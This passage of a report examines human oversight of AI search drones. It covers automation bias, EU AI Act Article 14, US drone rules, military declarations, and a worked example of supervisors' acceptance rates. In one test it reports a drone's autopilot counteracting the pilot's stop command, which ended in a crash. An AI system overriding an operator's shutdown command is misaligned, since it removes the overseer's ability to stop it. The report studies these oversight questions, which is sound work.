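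In one test, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors, but the drone's autopilot counteracted the command and the drone crashed. Other tests showed that pilots often left the throttle in the wrong position when several drones took off at once. The researchers removed the opportunity for this error by changing the take-off procedure so that pilots no longer had to move the throttle at that moment.

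Chambers and colleagues tested commands and changes of flight mode, not false reports. Their simulated pilot can press a switch at the wrong time but can't mistake a ball for a person. Developers could still use the method to measure how much harm a false report does. They could run the same search with a simulated supervisor who rejects the report at once, after a minute or never, and compare how much ground goes unsearched. They would then need to test real people to find out which response is most common.

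### What the rules require

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

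*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. If both articles applied to a search drone, its maker would have to give the supervisor a way to understand and override its reports, and the rescue service would have to choose a supervisor able to do both.

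Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of those rules were due to start (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

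The Act will also leave out many drones. Article 2 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to AI in drones that fall under EU aviation safety law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

Some search software might still fall under Article 14 because Annex III includes systems used to dispatch emergency services or decide their priorities. A program that uses drone reports to decide where a rescue team goes first could arguably count, but one that only labels video might not.

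Article 14 may not require anyone to measure automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers compliance questions, such as whether the interface is designed to reduce the bias, whether overseers know its risks and whether more than one person oversees each case. An organisation could answer yes to all three without knowing how often its staff accept a wrong output.

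#### Rules in the United States

The US rules for small drones, Part 107, do not allow one person to act as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive this limit, and some operators fly under other approvals. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. These would let one person oversee several highly automated aircraft.

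The Part 107 limit of one drone per person gives a supervisor fewer reports to check, but meeting it does not show that the supervisor would notice a false one, such as a report that identifies a ball as a missing hiker.

#### Military drones

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, mentions automation bias directly. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of this bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum standard for catching errors.

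No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. For now, drone supervisors have no new duties as a result of the talks.

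### Is human oversight a real safeguard?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Developers and regulators tell users to double-check a system's work, but the tools for doing so are "virtually absent". Long use of automation also weakens the skills and attention that oversight depends on. The paper is mainly about software agents, whose users may approve one request after another without paying much attention, but drone supervisors could easily fall into the same habit.

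On this view, a rule can make someone responsible for errors they cannot detect. A supervisor who sees only "person detected" and an override button can reject the report but has no basis for doing so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present.

The same paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The paper calls this a failure of Article 14 that the article "anticipates and cannot prevent". The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is only a share of the errors. It does not show how often clinicians followed wrong advice, and they may have made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

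CSET is more optimistic. It calls automation bias "tractable" and recommends better training, more consistent design and regular reviews of organisational policies. The West Point cadets' low error rate fits this view, although that study could not separate the effects of training and aptitude.

One of CSET's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a design change has worked. US regulators concluded that Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software. The update added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulators opened a new investigation the following April, and in November 2024 CSET still described the effect of the changes as unclear.

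The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. CSET accepts that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses, and they want employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. The two sides differ mainly on how far to rely on oversight before anyone has shown that such measures work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for AI policy in general, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected.

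Whether a supervisor does more good than harm also depends on how often the drone is right. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students who saw the software's full calculation accepted 91% of right recommendations and 27% of wrong ones. If drone supervisors did the same, the results on the two example missions would be:

| | Moorland sweep (15% of reports true) | Places where someone has reported a person (95% true) |
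|---|---|---|
| False reports rejected | 361 of 495 | 183 of 250 |
| True reports rejected | 8 of 90 | 405 of 4,500 |

On the moor, the supervisor would reject most of the false reports and few reports of real people. On the second mission, the supervisor would reject more than two true reports for every false one. Real supervisors would probably become more willing to accept reports as they learned that most were true, so they would miss fewer people but let more false reports through.

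A rescue service could test how often its own supervisors accept false reports. To be 95% confident that they accept fewer than 10%, it would have to stage 29 false reports and see every one rejected, assuming the responses were independent. With six supervisors, that is about five each. The service would have to mix these with many true reports, so that nobody could pass by rejecting everything.
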